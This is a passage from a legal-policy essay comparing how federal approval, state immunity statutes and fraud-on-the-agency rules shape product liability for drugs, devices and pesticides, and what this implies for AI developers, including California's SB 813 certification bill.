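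*Riegel* protects only devices the FDA has approved, which are few but among the most dangerous. In 2005, the FDA approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148, according to the opinion as published by FindLaw, a legal information site. When the FDA wrongly approves a device, the rule leaves the injured patient to bear the cost, which is the main criticism in *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a case note on the decision.

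### Drugs, and what the manufacturer could do alone

New drugs also go through a long federal review, and Wyeth sought similar protection in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her arm, which is riskier than using a drip. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label warned of the danger of hitting an artery but did not rule out direct injection, and a jury found the warning inadequate.

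The FDA approved Phenergan in 1955 and later reviewed its label several times. In 1998 it told Wyeth that the printed label must be identical to the approved text. Wyeth argued that it therefore could not have added the warning Levine wanted. The Court disagreed, six to three, because an FDA regulation allows a manufacturer to strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for the change, without waiting for approval. The FDA might have rejected the new wording afterwards, but without "clear evidence" that it would have, Wyeth could not prove that obeying both federal and state law was impossible.

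The scope of the FDA's review also mattered. The Vermont trial court had found no evidence that either the FDA or Wyeth gave more than passing attention to the choice between direct injection and a drip. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 statement that its approvals displaced state claims like Levine's, because the agency had not given the states a chance to comment. For most purposes, then, the FDA's approval of a brand-name drug sets a minimum standard, much like the statutes in the ordinary negligence cases.

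Claims over generic drugs turned out differently. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder, after taking generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. They argued that the labels should have warned more strongly about long-term use. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled against them five to four. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original, so its manufacturer cannot strengthen a warning alone. The FDA told the Court that the companies should have proposed a stronger label to the agency. The majority answered that proposing a change is different from making one, and that a company cannot independently obey state law if it needs the government's special permission and assistance to do so.

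The FDA had never decided that the stronger warning was unnecessary, and it ordered one in 2009, after both women had fallen ill. If their pharmacists had given them the brand-name pill, they could have sued under *Levine*. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, acknowledged that the difference would make little sense to them but thought it followed from the statutes Congress had written.

*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended *Mensing* to claims that a generic drug's design is defective. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and suffered a reaction that destroyed the skin on about 60% of her body and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million on the theory that the drug was unreasonably dangerous, whatever its label said. The Court, again divided five to four, reasoned that a manufacturer cannot redesign a one-molecule drug, so Mutual could have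 made sulindac safer only by changing the warning, which *Mensing* had held it could not do. An appeals court had suggested that Mutual could obey both state and federal law by withdrawing the drug. The majority rejected this argument because a company can always avoid a conflict by leaving the market, so impossibility preemption would never apply.

As in *Mensing*, the FDA had not rejected the warning at issue. After Bartlett's injury, it reviewed the whole class of painkillers and called for labels that named her condition. As Justice Jackson pointed out in her dissent in *Durnell*, the Court left open whether a claim could survive if it matched the federal ban on selling misbranded drugs, which can require a manufacturer to withdraw a product.

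### Clear evidence and a fully informed agency

*Levine* did not explain what would count as clear evidence that the FDA would have refused a warning, and lower courts disagreed for ten years. The Court addressed the question in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 people had sued Merck after taking Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, and suffering unusual thigh bone fractures. The FDA had approved the drug in 1995 without a warning about such fractures.

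In 2008, as reports of such fractures accumulated, Merck asked to add language to two parts of the label. The FDA agreed to mention the fractures in the list of adverse reactions. It rejected Merck's longer passage for the section on precautions, explaining in a letter that the "stress fractures" described there might not be clearly related to the unusual ones. Merck took this as a refusal to allow any warning. The patients argued that the FDA was objecting to the wording, since stress fractures are usually minor, and that Merck should have tried again with an accurate description. By 2011 the label carried a warning.

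Under *Albrecht*, a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law would require, and that the FDA responded that it would not approve that warning. The FDA must also have acted with the force of law, for instance by issuing a regulation or formally rejecting a proposed label. A judge decides whether the manufacturer has met these requirements, because the question is mainly about the meaning of an agency's decision. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Merck had met them.

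The first of these conditions is the closest thing in preemption law to a check on the quality of testing. A company cannot rely on the agency's refusal if it withheld studies that might have changed the agency's mind, or if it never properly asked the question. But the condition applies only when a company tries to prove impossibility in this way. *Riegel* attaches no such condition to an approved device, and under *Buckman* (2001), federal law generally bars patients from basing a claim on fraud against the agency.

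All nine justices agreed on the result in *Albrecht*, but three were less sure that an agency must reject a warning before federal law can displace a damages claim. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, noted that a 2007 statute requires the FDA to act when it learns of new safety information that belongs on a label. If the agency has studied such information and required nothing, he thought, the logical conclusion is that it found no warning justified. The majority did not adopt this view, which would matter to any company that sends its test results to a regulator and hears nothing back.

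### Pesticide labels: *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment 7–2 on 25 June 2026.

Much like the medical device statute, the federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Before registering a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must find that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or requires a change. Justice Kavanaugh concluded that a state-law claim demanding a cancer warning imposed a requirement beyond those in federal law, and he called *Riegel* "dispositive".

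He also relied on how closely the EPA had examined this danger. In 1991 it had classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as unlikely to cause cancer, and it re-examined the question after an international agency called the chemical a probable carcinogen in 2015. He wrote that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific determination that a cancer warning was not required, not on "the mere fact of 'registration'". He distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers complained that a pesticide had stunted their crops, on this ground. The EPA does not check whether pesticides work when it registers them, so it had made no decision on that subject that state law could contradict.

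Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the majority had turned an official opinion into a law. The statute provides that registration is only initial evidence of compliance and is no defense to a charge of misbranding, which includes selling a pesticide without a necessary warning. She pointed out that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn that the container could leak, then soon decided the label was inadequate and fined Monsanto for using it. She reasoned that if approval could not protect Monsanto from the EPA, it should not protect the company from a customer suing over the same duty. The majority answered that the registration provision applied to federal enforcement, not state lawsuits.

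The two sides also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added the warning without the EPA's prior approval. Jackson cited at least six occasions on which the EPA had let manufacturers do this with cancer warnings for particular states. Kavanaugh read the regulations as requiring approval, but he said the answer would not matter, because a state that made the warning compulsory would be adding to the federal requirements even if Monsanto was free to add it voluntarily.

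*Durnell* changed the law for pesticides, since most courts that had considered the argument had rejected it. Its effect on other products is less certain. Dechert, a law firm, expects the reasoning to extend to products with similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods. *SCOTUS*, a summary by lawyers in National Law Review, describes the holding more cautiously, as applying "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk". Crowell & Moring, another firm, likewise advises in *Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims Challenging EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels* that the defense may depend on how deeply and specifically the agency reviewed the danger. The Court did not rule on implied preemption, so *Levine* and *Albrecht* still govern brand-name prescription drugs.

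Justice Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether an agency's decision, as opposed to a statute, can override state law. He also warned that large companies often welcome strict federal approval requirements because smaller competitors cannot afford to meet them.

### When an agency's decision protects a company

The cases suggest that protection follows a binding agency decision on the specific risk, and that a company gains little by handing over data. This explains *Lohr*, *Levine* and *Durnell* well. It does not explain the generic drug cases, where the companies won although the FDA had never decided against the warning. Comparing what the agency had decided with what the company was free to do gives a better fit:

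| Case | What the agency had decided about the danger | Could the company have made the change alone? | Did federal law bar the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | Nothing; it found the device equivalent to older ones | Yes, since the FDA required no particular design | No |
| *Riegel* | That the device as a whole was reasonably safe and effective | No | Yes |
| *Levine* | Little or nothing about direct injection | Yes | No |
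| *Mensing* | Nothing against a stronger warning | No | Yes |
| *Bartlett* | Nothing against a stronger warning | No | Yes |
| *Albrecht* | Disputed | Only if the FDA would have accepted it | Left to the lower courts |
| *Durnell* | That no cancer warning was required | No, according to the majority | Yes |

The claims failed where federal law prevented the company from doing what the plaintiffs said it should have done. This usually happens because of a federal decision on the specific risk, but a rule that doesn't address the risk can have the same effect, such as the requirement that generic drug labels match brand-name labels. The table also shows that a thorough review is not enough to block a claim. The FDA reviewed Phenergan at least as seriously as it reviewed many devices, yet Wyeth lost because it was still free to do more.

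*Riegel* also fits the simple principle only loosely. The FDA's approval was specific to the catheter, but the Court did not ask whether the agency had considered what would happen at ten atmospheres in a calcified artery. Once the agency has approved a device, the protection extends even to dangers nobody at the agency considered. The EPA's record on glyphosate was also imperfect, since in 2022 a federal appeals court had vacated the agency's most recent decision. The majority mentioned this in a citation and relied on the longer history.

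### Three AI regimes

Suppose federal law required the developer in the hospital case only to test whether its own model helps with cyberattacks and publish the result. No agency would have decided anything, even if the developer had to send the result to a regulator, because the regulator would merely keep it on file. The developer would also remain free to test more rigorously or add safeguards. The patients' claims would therefore survive, as Levine's did.

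That could change if Congress added a clause like the one for devices and prescribed the test in detail, including the tools and the number of attempts. The patients' complaint that the developer should have used better tools would then look like a demand for something "in addition to" the federal requirement. A bare instruction to test would probably not have this effect, because it resembles the general manufacturing rules in *Lohr*. Even under a detailed rule, the patients could argue that their other complaint, that the developer released the model without proper safeguards, was not about testing.

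An outside audit would improve the developer's evidence of care but would not by itself displace state law. *Albrecht* requires an agency's refusal to carry the force of federal law, and a private auditor's decision cannot. If a regulator merely confirmed that an audit had taken place, its role would resemble the FDA's in clearing Medtronic's pacemaker lead, especially if auditors passed any model that was no more dangerous than those already on sale. That comparison may be a sensible way to decide which models need attention, but it would let an unsafe model through whenever the earlier ones were unsafe too.

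A federal licence could protect the developer much more. Suppose an agency examined the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, found the risk acceptable, fixed the safeguards and forbade changes without permission. If the statute also had a preemption clause like the one for devices, *Riegel* would be a strong precedent for dismissing the patients' claims, including negligent testing. The developer could win even if the agency had relied on a test with poor tools. The patients would still have parallel claims, for example that the developer had released a different model from the one in its application or had failed to report attacks that it had to report.

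Without such a clause, the outcome would depend on the details of the licence. If the developer could add safeguards first and notify the agency afterwards, as Wyeth could with its label, it would have to show that the agency had been fully informed and would have refused those safeguards. A developer that had seen its model complete an attack when given better tools, and had not told the agency, could not show that the agency had been fully informed.

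*Riegel* would be hard to apply to AI in practice. An approved catheter stays almost exactly as it was when the FDA examined it, but a developer may revise a model many times a year, and customers and criminals attach their own tools to it. If every revision needed approval, the agency might fall behind as the FDA did, and Congress would be tempted to create a quicker route for models similar to earlier ones. *Riegel*'s protection would then cover few of the models in use.

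In the United States, developers publish their own test results, as OpenAI does in its system cards, and outsiders test some models by agreement. As of early October 2026, Congress had not enacted a law that requires federal approval before a company releases a general-purpose AI model, or one that bars damages claims because a model passed an evaluation, though members have introduced bills on AI liability. The nearest equivalent is the FDA's process, because software that qualifies as a medical device needs the same clearance or approval as other devices of its class. *Riegel* could protect the manufacturer of an approved diagnostic program, but not the developer in the hospital case, whose model no federal agency has approved.

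## State laws that make drug approval a defense

A state legislature can give compliance more weight than the courts do, without action by Congress. Michigan went furthest, making companies immune from most suits over FDA-approved drugs from 1996 to 2024, including claims that federal law would have allowed under *Levine*. Other states give approval less weight. These statutes usually make an exception for companies that deceived the FDA, but federal courts have made that exception hard to use.

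### Michigan's 1995 law

Michigan used to follow the ordinary rule on compliance, according to the Second Circuit's *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert & Co* (2006). Public Act 249 of 1995 changed this for drugs. The act said that an approved drug is "not defective or unreasonably dangerous, and the manufacturer or seller is not liable", wording that appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 410* (2023), which later deleted it. The company had to show only that the FDA had approved the drug as safe and effective, and that the drug and its label matched the approval when they left the company's control.

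A company lost this protection if it sold the drug after the FDA had withdrawn approval or ordered it off the market, or if it bribed an FDA official to get or keep approval. It also lost protection if it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that federal law required it to submit, and the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval had it received accurate information.

The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), a staff analysis of the repeal, summarises the original debate. Supporters argued that lawsuits left drug companies with less money for research, held back newer and safer drugs, and raised insurance premiums. Opponents replied that Michigan already capped some damages and that product liability cases were becoming less common.

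In 2001 a state appeals court struck the law down because it made the FDA the final judge of drug safety in Michigan, a power the court thought the legislature could not delegate. Michigan's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). It reasoned that the legislature had only attached a legal consequence to a finding the FDA makes for its own purposes, much as other statutes rely on federal standards for weights, measures and the time of day. The comparison makes drug approval look more independent than it is, because the FDA relies on evidence supplied by the company that wants to sell the drug. Still, the court's reasoning would seem to let a state grant immunity based on a federal agency's finding about an AI model.

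### Lost claims and repeal

Men who said Johnson & Johnson's antipsychotic Risperdal had made them grow breasts, and that nobody had warned them, shared a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars. Because of the immunity, courts dismissed the Michigan plaintiffs, who got nothing from the settlement, and the state's Medicaid program could not recover what it had paid for mastectomies. *Michigan Product Liability Law* (2024), by Tucker Ellis, a law firm that defends manufacturers, reports that the statute also led to mass dismissals in litigation over the chemotherapy drug Taxotere and a group of heartburn drugs.

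Some Michigan patients who had taken the diabetes drug Rezulin sued in California, but it did not help. Their lawyer admitted that he was their only connection to the state, and California's own rules required the court to apply the law of Michigan, where the patients lived and had fallen ill. If one state had such a law for AI, the patients in the hospital case might be unable to sue, while patients harmed by the same attack at a hospital across the state line could recover full damages.

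Courts also applied the immunity to lawsuits that were not framed as product liability claims. Michigan's attorney general sued Merck for $20 million, alleging that the company had misrepresented the safety of its painkiller Vioxx and so caused Medicaid to pay for the drug. In 2011, a state appeals court held that the drug law barred the suit. In 2020, courts dismissed the state's negligence and public nuisance claims against opioid distributors, as well as a county's claims of fraudulent opioid marketing.

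Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal on 7 December 2023, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal* (2023). It became Public Act 285 of 2023 and took effect on 13 February 2024. It did not revive claims for harm suffered under the old law. Supporters of repeal argued that lawsuits are a second layer of protection that can reveal side effects nobody had studied before approval. Opponents thought the FDA's review was rigorous enough, and proposed replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug is safe.

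Michigan law already contained something close to that proposal, and the repeal left it in place. Under subsection (4) of the same provision (Michigan Legislature, *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, 1961), a court presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the "aspect of the product that allegedly caused the harm" met a relevant statutory standard or had the responsible agency's approval. The subsection covers all products. Contrary to the usual rule, it does not let a court presume negligence when a manufacturer breaks a safety standard.

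A developer could try to rely on subsection (4) if Michigan's courts treated an AI model as a product. A statute that only required a cyberattack test would give weak support for the presumption, because it sets no standard for the model itself. The developer would have a better argument if the statute banned the release of any model that scored above a set threshold, since a passing model would then comply on the same issue the patients complain about.

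### Texas and the milder statutes

Texas adopted a narrower rule in 2003. The statute, as quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *Lofton v. McNeil Consumer & Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2012), creates a rebuttable presumption that the defendant is "not liable with respect to the allegations involving failure to provide adequate warnings" if the FDA approved the warnings. The presumption does not cover claims of defective design or manufacturing.

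Good evidence of carelessness is not enough to overcome the Texas presumption. The plaintiff must establish one of several listed facts, according to FindLaw's *Texas Sets Pace in Drug Tort Reform*, an article by lawyers who had lobbied for the law with a drug company client. One is that the defendant "withheld from or misrepresented to" the FDA required information that was material and causally related to the injury. Unlike in Michigan, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the FDA would have refused approval. Other listed facts, set out in FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, cover injuries from uses that the FDA had not approved, and bribery that made the approved warnings inadequate.

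*FDA Preemption of State Tort Law in Drug Regulation* (Schuck, 2008) lists weaker versions of this defense that were in force at the time. New Jersey presumed that a drug warning was adequate if the FDA had approved it. Tennessee presumed that any product was not unreasonably dangerous if its maker had complied with government standards for "design, inspection, testing, manufacture, labeling, warning or instructions". Because that list includes testing, a Tennessee developer could argue that complying with a testing rule alone raises the presumption.

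Several states restricted only punitive damages. Arizona, Ohio and Oregon barred them for drugs made and labelled as the FDA had approved, and North Dakota barred them for any product that complied with federal statutes or regulations. A rule like North Dakota's could have spared Riegel the $1,000,000 punitive award in *Gryc*, because Riegel's cloth had passed the federal test.

A Michigan provision on cannabis, enacted in 2013, is the closest match to a legal shield for a passed evaluation. Under LegalFix's *Section 333.8309 Liability* (2019), a copy of the text, pharmaceutical-grade cannabis is not defective, and the licensed facility that sold it is not liable, if the product "was tested and determined to meet the standards". In a drug case the FDA has at least weighed the evidence, but here the defense depends directly on the test result. That may be reasonable for a plant product if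 laboratories can reliably measure what is in it. The same wording would be riskier for AI models, because their test results depend heavily on how testers elicit their capabilities.

### Fraud on the agency: *Buckman*

The exception for deceiving the FDA was meant to keep dishonest companies from benefiting from these laws. The U.S. Supreme Court undermined it in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), although that case did not involve an immunity statute.

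The product was a set of bone screws and plates made by AcroMed. In 1984 AcroMed asked the FDA to clear them for spinal surgery, and the agency refused. It refused again in 1985, noting risks that other spinal devices did not have. AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into its parts, renamed them, and applied to sell them for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them in February 1986. Surgeons put the screws into patients' spines anyway, which the law allows, and about 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many patients alleged that the companies had lied about the intended use and that the screws would never have reached the market otherwise.

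All nine justices agreed that these claims failed. Chief Justice Rehnquist, whose opinion FindLaw reproduces, reasoned that a company's dealings with a federal agency are a federal matter. The FDA can investigate fraud, seize products, seek penalties and pursue prosecutions, and it has to balance policing fraud against getting useful devices to patients quickly. He thought that if juries in 50 states could also punish incomplete disclosure, companies would send the agency "a deluge of information" it did not want.

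Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed only because the FDA knew of the allegations and had left the screws on the market, so the patients could not prove that the lie had made any difference. He would have allowed a suit if the FDA itself had found fraud and acted to remove the product. He called the majority's result harsh because it could leave people injured by fraud on an agency without a remedy, even when a lawsuit would not harm the agency.

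### The split over the fraud exception

*Buckman* concerned lawsuits in which fraud on the agency was the whole claim. In Michigan and Texas, patients brought ordinary claims about dangerous drugs, and fraud came up only because they had to show it to overcome the company's defense. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether this difference mattered.

Julia Garcia took the painkiller Duract in 1997, suffered liver failure and needed a transplant. She argued that *Buckman* had made Michigan's fraud exception unusable and that the court should therefore strike down the immunity too. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (FindLaw, 2004), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, mostly accepted the first argument but rejected the second. It held that patients could use the exceptions only if the federal government itself had found fraud or bribery. It upheld the immunity because it believed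 Michigan's legislature would have preferred immunity with a weakened exception to no immunity. The judges denied that this gave companies a licence to deceive the FDA, since the federal government could still punish them.

The Second Circuit, in New York, disagreed two years later in *Desiano*, the Rezulin case. Judge Calabresi pointed out that the patients were suing over traditional duties owed to them, not a duty owed to the FDA. They raised fraud to answer the company's defense and did not need it to establish their claims. He also doubted that the exception would cause companies to flood the FDA with paperwork.

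The federal government sided with the manufacturer when the case reached the Supreme Court. In its brief, *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent*, the Justice Department cited the FDA's own procedures for dealing with false statements in drug applications and the right of any citizen to petition the agency. Chief Justice Roberts did not take part, and the other justices split four to four. The tie left *Desiano* standing but set no precedent, as McGuireWoods explains in *Supreme Court Deadlock on Whether Michigan “Fraud-on-the-FDA” Exception is Pre-empted Under Buckman* (2008).

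The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, followed *Garcia* in *Lofton*. Christopher Lofton took Motrin for a fever in May 2000, developed a rare disease that destroys the skin, and died in June. His family claimed that the label should have warned of the disease. In 2005, people whom the manufacturer described as the plaintiffs' experts had petitioned the FDA for a stronger label, alleging that ibuprofen manufacturers had withheld safety information. The FDA answered that it had no evidence of withholding. Chief Judge Jones held that the family could not use the Texas exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud, because any trial on the question would re-examine the agency's work. She did not think it mattered whether the plaintiffs raised fraud as part of their claim or in reply to a defense.

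*Desiano* seems to better describe what the patients were suing about, though *Lofton* is right that a trial under either approach would involve the same evidence about what the company told the FDA. *Garcia*'s result is hard to square with Michigan's law, which offered immunity to companies that had been honest with the FDA. The court left that immunity intact but stopped patients from contesting it in most cases of dishonesty. A trial court later applied *Garcia*'s rule to a patient who complained that Genentech had failed to send safety data to the FDA after approval. According to the appeal opinion on FindLaw, the trial court dismissed her claim because she had not alleged that the FDA had found fraud.

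Such findings may be rare. Witnesses told Michigan's legislators that federal agencies hesitate to pursue a company for deliberate deception because a conviction would bar it from selling to Medicare and Medicaid.

### Whether approval should end the lawsuit

In *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation*, Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues (1994) make the economic case for a defense, arguing that how much deterrence tort law should add depends on how much regulation already provides. They conclude that the FDA's regime deters risk adequately, so liability is generally inappropriate for a company that complied, and tort law should serve mainly to encourage compliance. They also criticise design claims for protecting only drugs without side effects, and want Congress to limit liability.

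Schuck makes much the same argument as Rose-Ackerman, reasoning that the FDA aims for the best balance of safety, effectiveness and cost. He concedes that there are respectable arguments, some drawn from the FDA's own past statements, that the agency does not really pursue that balance. He adds that juries in two states may reach opposite verdicts on the same label.

Green, in *Statutory Compliance and Tort Liability* (1997), accepts that the FDA has superior expertise and that the defense is attractive, but he objects on practical grounds. Working out whether a company complied with everything the FDA required could be long and complicated, and would replace the existing dispute or add to it. He also worries that the defense might slow the flow of new information to doctors about risks that emerge after a drug is on sale. Tobias, in *FDA Regulatory Compliance Reconsidered* (2008), treats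 drugs as the best case for such a defense and still finds that its disadvantages outweigh its benefits. Like Schwartz, he notes that regulators depend on companies for information, and he reports that the FDA is also under pressure to approve drugs quickly.

Michigan's experience suggests that Green identified a real tradeoff. *Garcia* spared companies the long inquiry he predicted, because a court only had to check whether the FDA had found fraud. But a company that had deceived the agency could keep its immunity if the federal government never established the deception. Letting patients prove the deception themselves makes the defense fairer but saves much less litigation.

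Viscusi and colleagues' argument, like Logue's, does little to support a defense for an AI developer whose only obligation was to run a test it designed itself.

The Michigan debate produced little evidence on whether the immunity made drugs safer, cheaper or easier to get. The legislature's staff analysis measured none of these. It estimated that Michigan courts would receive about 250 product liability cases a year, with a small but unknown number involving drugs. The analysis concluded that the effect of repeal on how companies market drugs and doctors prescribe them "cannot be determined". It also cited an estimate that opioid addiction and overdose deaths cost Michigan $41.4 billion in 2017, but did not attribute any of that cost to the immunity.

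The effect of Michigan's law on drug safety would be hard to study well, even now that the repeal allows a comparison of the years before and after. Companies develop, test and label drugs for the whole country, so one state's law probably changes their behaviour very little, and any change in safety would be spread across all 50 states. Michigan's record is much better evidence of how immunity affects injured people's claims than of how it affects drug safety.

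### What a fraud exception would need in an AI case

Suppose a state gave the developer in the hospital case a complete defense for passing a required evaluation, unless it had withheld information from the regulator. If the regulator were a state agency, *Buckman* would probably not stop the patients from proving that the developer had withheld information, because that decision rests on the federal government's control over its own dealings with companies. If the developer reported to a federal agency, a court could follow *Garcia* and *Lofton* and refuse to hear evidence of deception until the agency itself had found that the developer deceived it.

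Even a state-law exception would depend on the reporting rules. Michigan's applied only to information that the company was required to submit. If an AI statute had a similar exception and required a developer to report only one official test, the developer could keep its defense while withholding a second run in which the same model, with better tools, completed an attack. The exception also would not apply to a developer that had never tried the better tools, because it would have no such result to withhold.

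Even where the rules did require disclosure, someone would still have to find the missing result. The plaintiffs in *Gryc* had Riegel's internal correspondence, but a company with immunity may never have to hand over such records. The trial judge in *Desiano* dismissed the patients' claims on the pleadings, before any trial of what the manufacturer had told the FDA. A regulator can find an omission only if it can inspect the developer's test logs or an employee reports it. The FDA told the petitioners in the Motrin case that it had no evidence of undisclosed safety information, but an agency will seldom have evidence that a withheld study exists.

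## What AI laws and bills say a passed evaluation is worth in a damages suit

In March 2025, a California state senator proposed a defense for AI roughly like Michigan's for drugs. Private organisations would certify AI models, and a certificate would defeat most claims for injury or property damage. The governor signed the bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, after the defense had been removed. Under the new law, an audit is relevant evidence, which is close to the ordinary rule on compliance. A 2026 Illinois bill would protect developers that publish safety reports, and members of Congress have introduced bills both to ease and to restrict suits against developers.

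### SB 813 as first proposed

On 26 March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended California's SB 813 to propose a scheme for certifying AI (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft*, 2025). The attorney general would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), to audit developers and certify their models and applications. Under § 8898.4, anyone sued for personal injury or property damage caused by AI would have "an affirmative defense to liability" if an MRO had certified the model or application at the time of the injury. The only exception would be for claims of intentional misconduct.

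The defense attached to the model, so a business that used a certified model carelessly could rely on it just as the developer could. It defeated liability in general, so it would have covered product defect claims as well as negligence claims. Unlike Michigan's law, it had no separate exception for companies that had deceived the body whose approval protected them. An injured person would have had to argue that lying to an MRO was itself intentional misconduct, and the text left unclear whether intending to deceive was enough or whether the developer must have intended the injury.

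The bill left the quality of testing largely to the MROs. Each applicant had to submit a plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" and for dealing with particular dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan also had to cover what developers must disclose about risks they had detected, and which changes to a model would require a new certificate, an important question because developers revise their models so often.

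The attorney general would judge the rigor of an applicant's evaluation methods before designating it an MRO, but could not modify its plan. The main check on an MRO's independence from the industry was its annual audit of itself. If a certified model caused significant harm, the attorney general could revoke the MRO's designation. That might protect people injured later, but it would not restore the first victims' claims, because the defense depended only on whether the certificate was in force when they were hurt.

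McNerney's draft included legislative findings that less risk of litigation would encourage investment and that the prospect of legal protection would encourage developers to take more care. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI was changing too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, told the committee's staff that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to become MROs.

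### Why the defense was dropped

The defense lasted about five weeks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis written for the bill's hearing on 29 April 2025, criticized the defense as near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not recover from the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death.

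The staff also expected the defense to weaken the incentive to look for danger. Once a model was certified, its developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Businesses that used the model would be better off not examining it, since knowing of a problem would make them easier to accuse of intentional misconduct. MROs would compete for customers and might lower their standards to attract them. The staff based these predictions on reasoning rather than data, but the one about businesses using the model follows fairly directly from the bill's text, which removed liability for everything except intentional misconduct.

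They contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill on powerful AI models that the governor had vetoed. They wrote that SB 1047 would have set a floor for developers' conduct, while SB 813 set a ceiling. Logue would let a standard replace tort liability only if it was both an efficient floor and an efficient ceiling. Nobody could know in advance whether the standards of an MRO that did not yet exist would be either.

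The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that the defense was unnecessary because a developer could already tell the jury that it had met an MRO's standards if they were good, and injured people should not lose their claims because of poor ones. Three advocacy groups pointed out in a joint letter that a developer whose armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane would keep the defense even if the MRO had begun decertification, as long as the certificate was still in force on the day of the crash.

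The technology industry's trade associations also opposed the bill, but for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were undefined and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical knowledge to choose MROs. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies and worried that industry would have too little say. These groups evidently thought the legal protection wasn't worth the uncertainty of a new certification system.

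### From a presumption to nothing

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 10–0. Under the 1 May 2025 version, a court would presume that a developer had used due care if its model held an MRO's certification when the injury occurred. Only developers could use the presumption, so the company with the self-driving cars lost its protection.

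The presumption was also easy to defeat. A plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption", and one credible expert who criticised the testing would probably have been enough. A presumption of due care would also have made little difference in a product liability claim, where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. It would therefore have helped developers mainly in weak cases, where the plaintiff had no real evidence.

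The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of legislation. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that the presumption could make trials more complex and estimated the cost of a day in court at about $10,500. It also said the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would not otherwise have brought, which is surprising, since the presumption favoured defendants. The committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for costly measures, and on 23 May 2025 declined to release it.

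McNerney removed the presumption in amendments dated 5 January 2026. Neither the summary of that version in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) nor the list of provisions in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) includes a rule on damages suits. The Senate analysis still mentions a presumption in its note on costs, but only because it repeats the previous year's estimate. Neither document gives a reason for the removal. Cost is a plausible one, because the Appropriations staff had expected the presumption to burden the courts. The committee approved the new version 5–2 on 22 January, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 five days later.

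The January version called for developers to seek certification but didn't require it or offer a legal reward. TechNet objected that the framework lacked "clear incentives". In 2025, the Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested one possible incentive, that a certified model would be easier to sell to businesses, consumers and government buyers. It is uncertain whether buyers' trust alone would persuade a developer to pay for a demanding audit, particularly if its competitors didn't.

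### How the evidence clause got into the bill

On 16 June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill again. Under the new version, a seven-member state commission would publish two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would test whether an AI system met California law, and an advanced safety standard would test whether it went well beyond that. For the advanced standard, the commission would have to consider foreseeable misuse and whether the developer had done enough to prevent it.

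This might have given a court the kind of specific, expert standard that carries the most weight under the products Restatement. But the California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and that the bill didn't make clear whether the public could comment on the standards before they took effect. A plaintiff could have used both points to argue that passing an audit deserved little weight.

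The provision on lawsuits came from the next hearing, on 1 July. In a suit over harm caused by AI, the fact that the system had been audited under one of the commission's standards would be relevant but not conclusive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the provision among amendments that McNerney accepted in response to "further stakeholder feedback", without naming the stakeholder.

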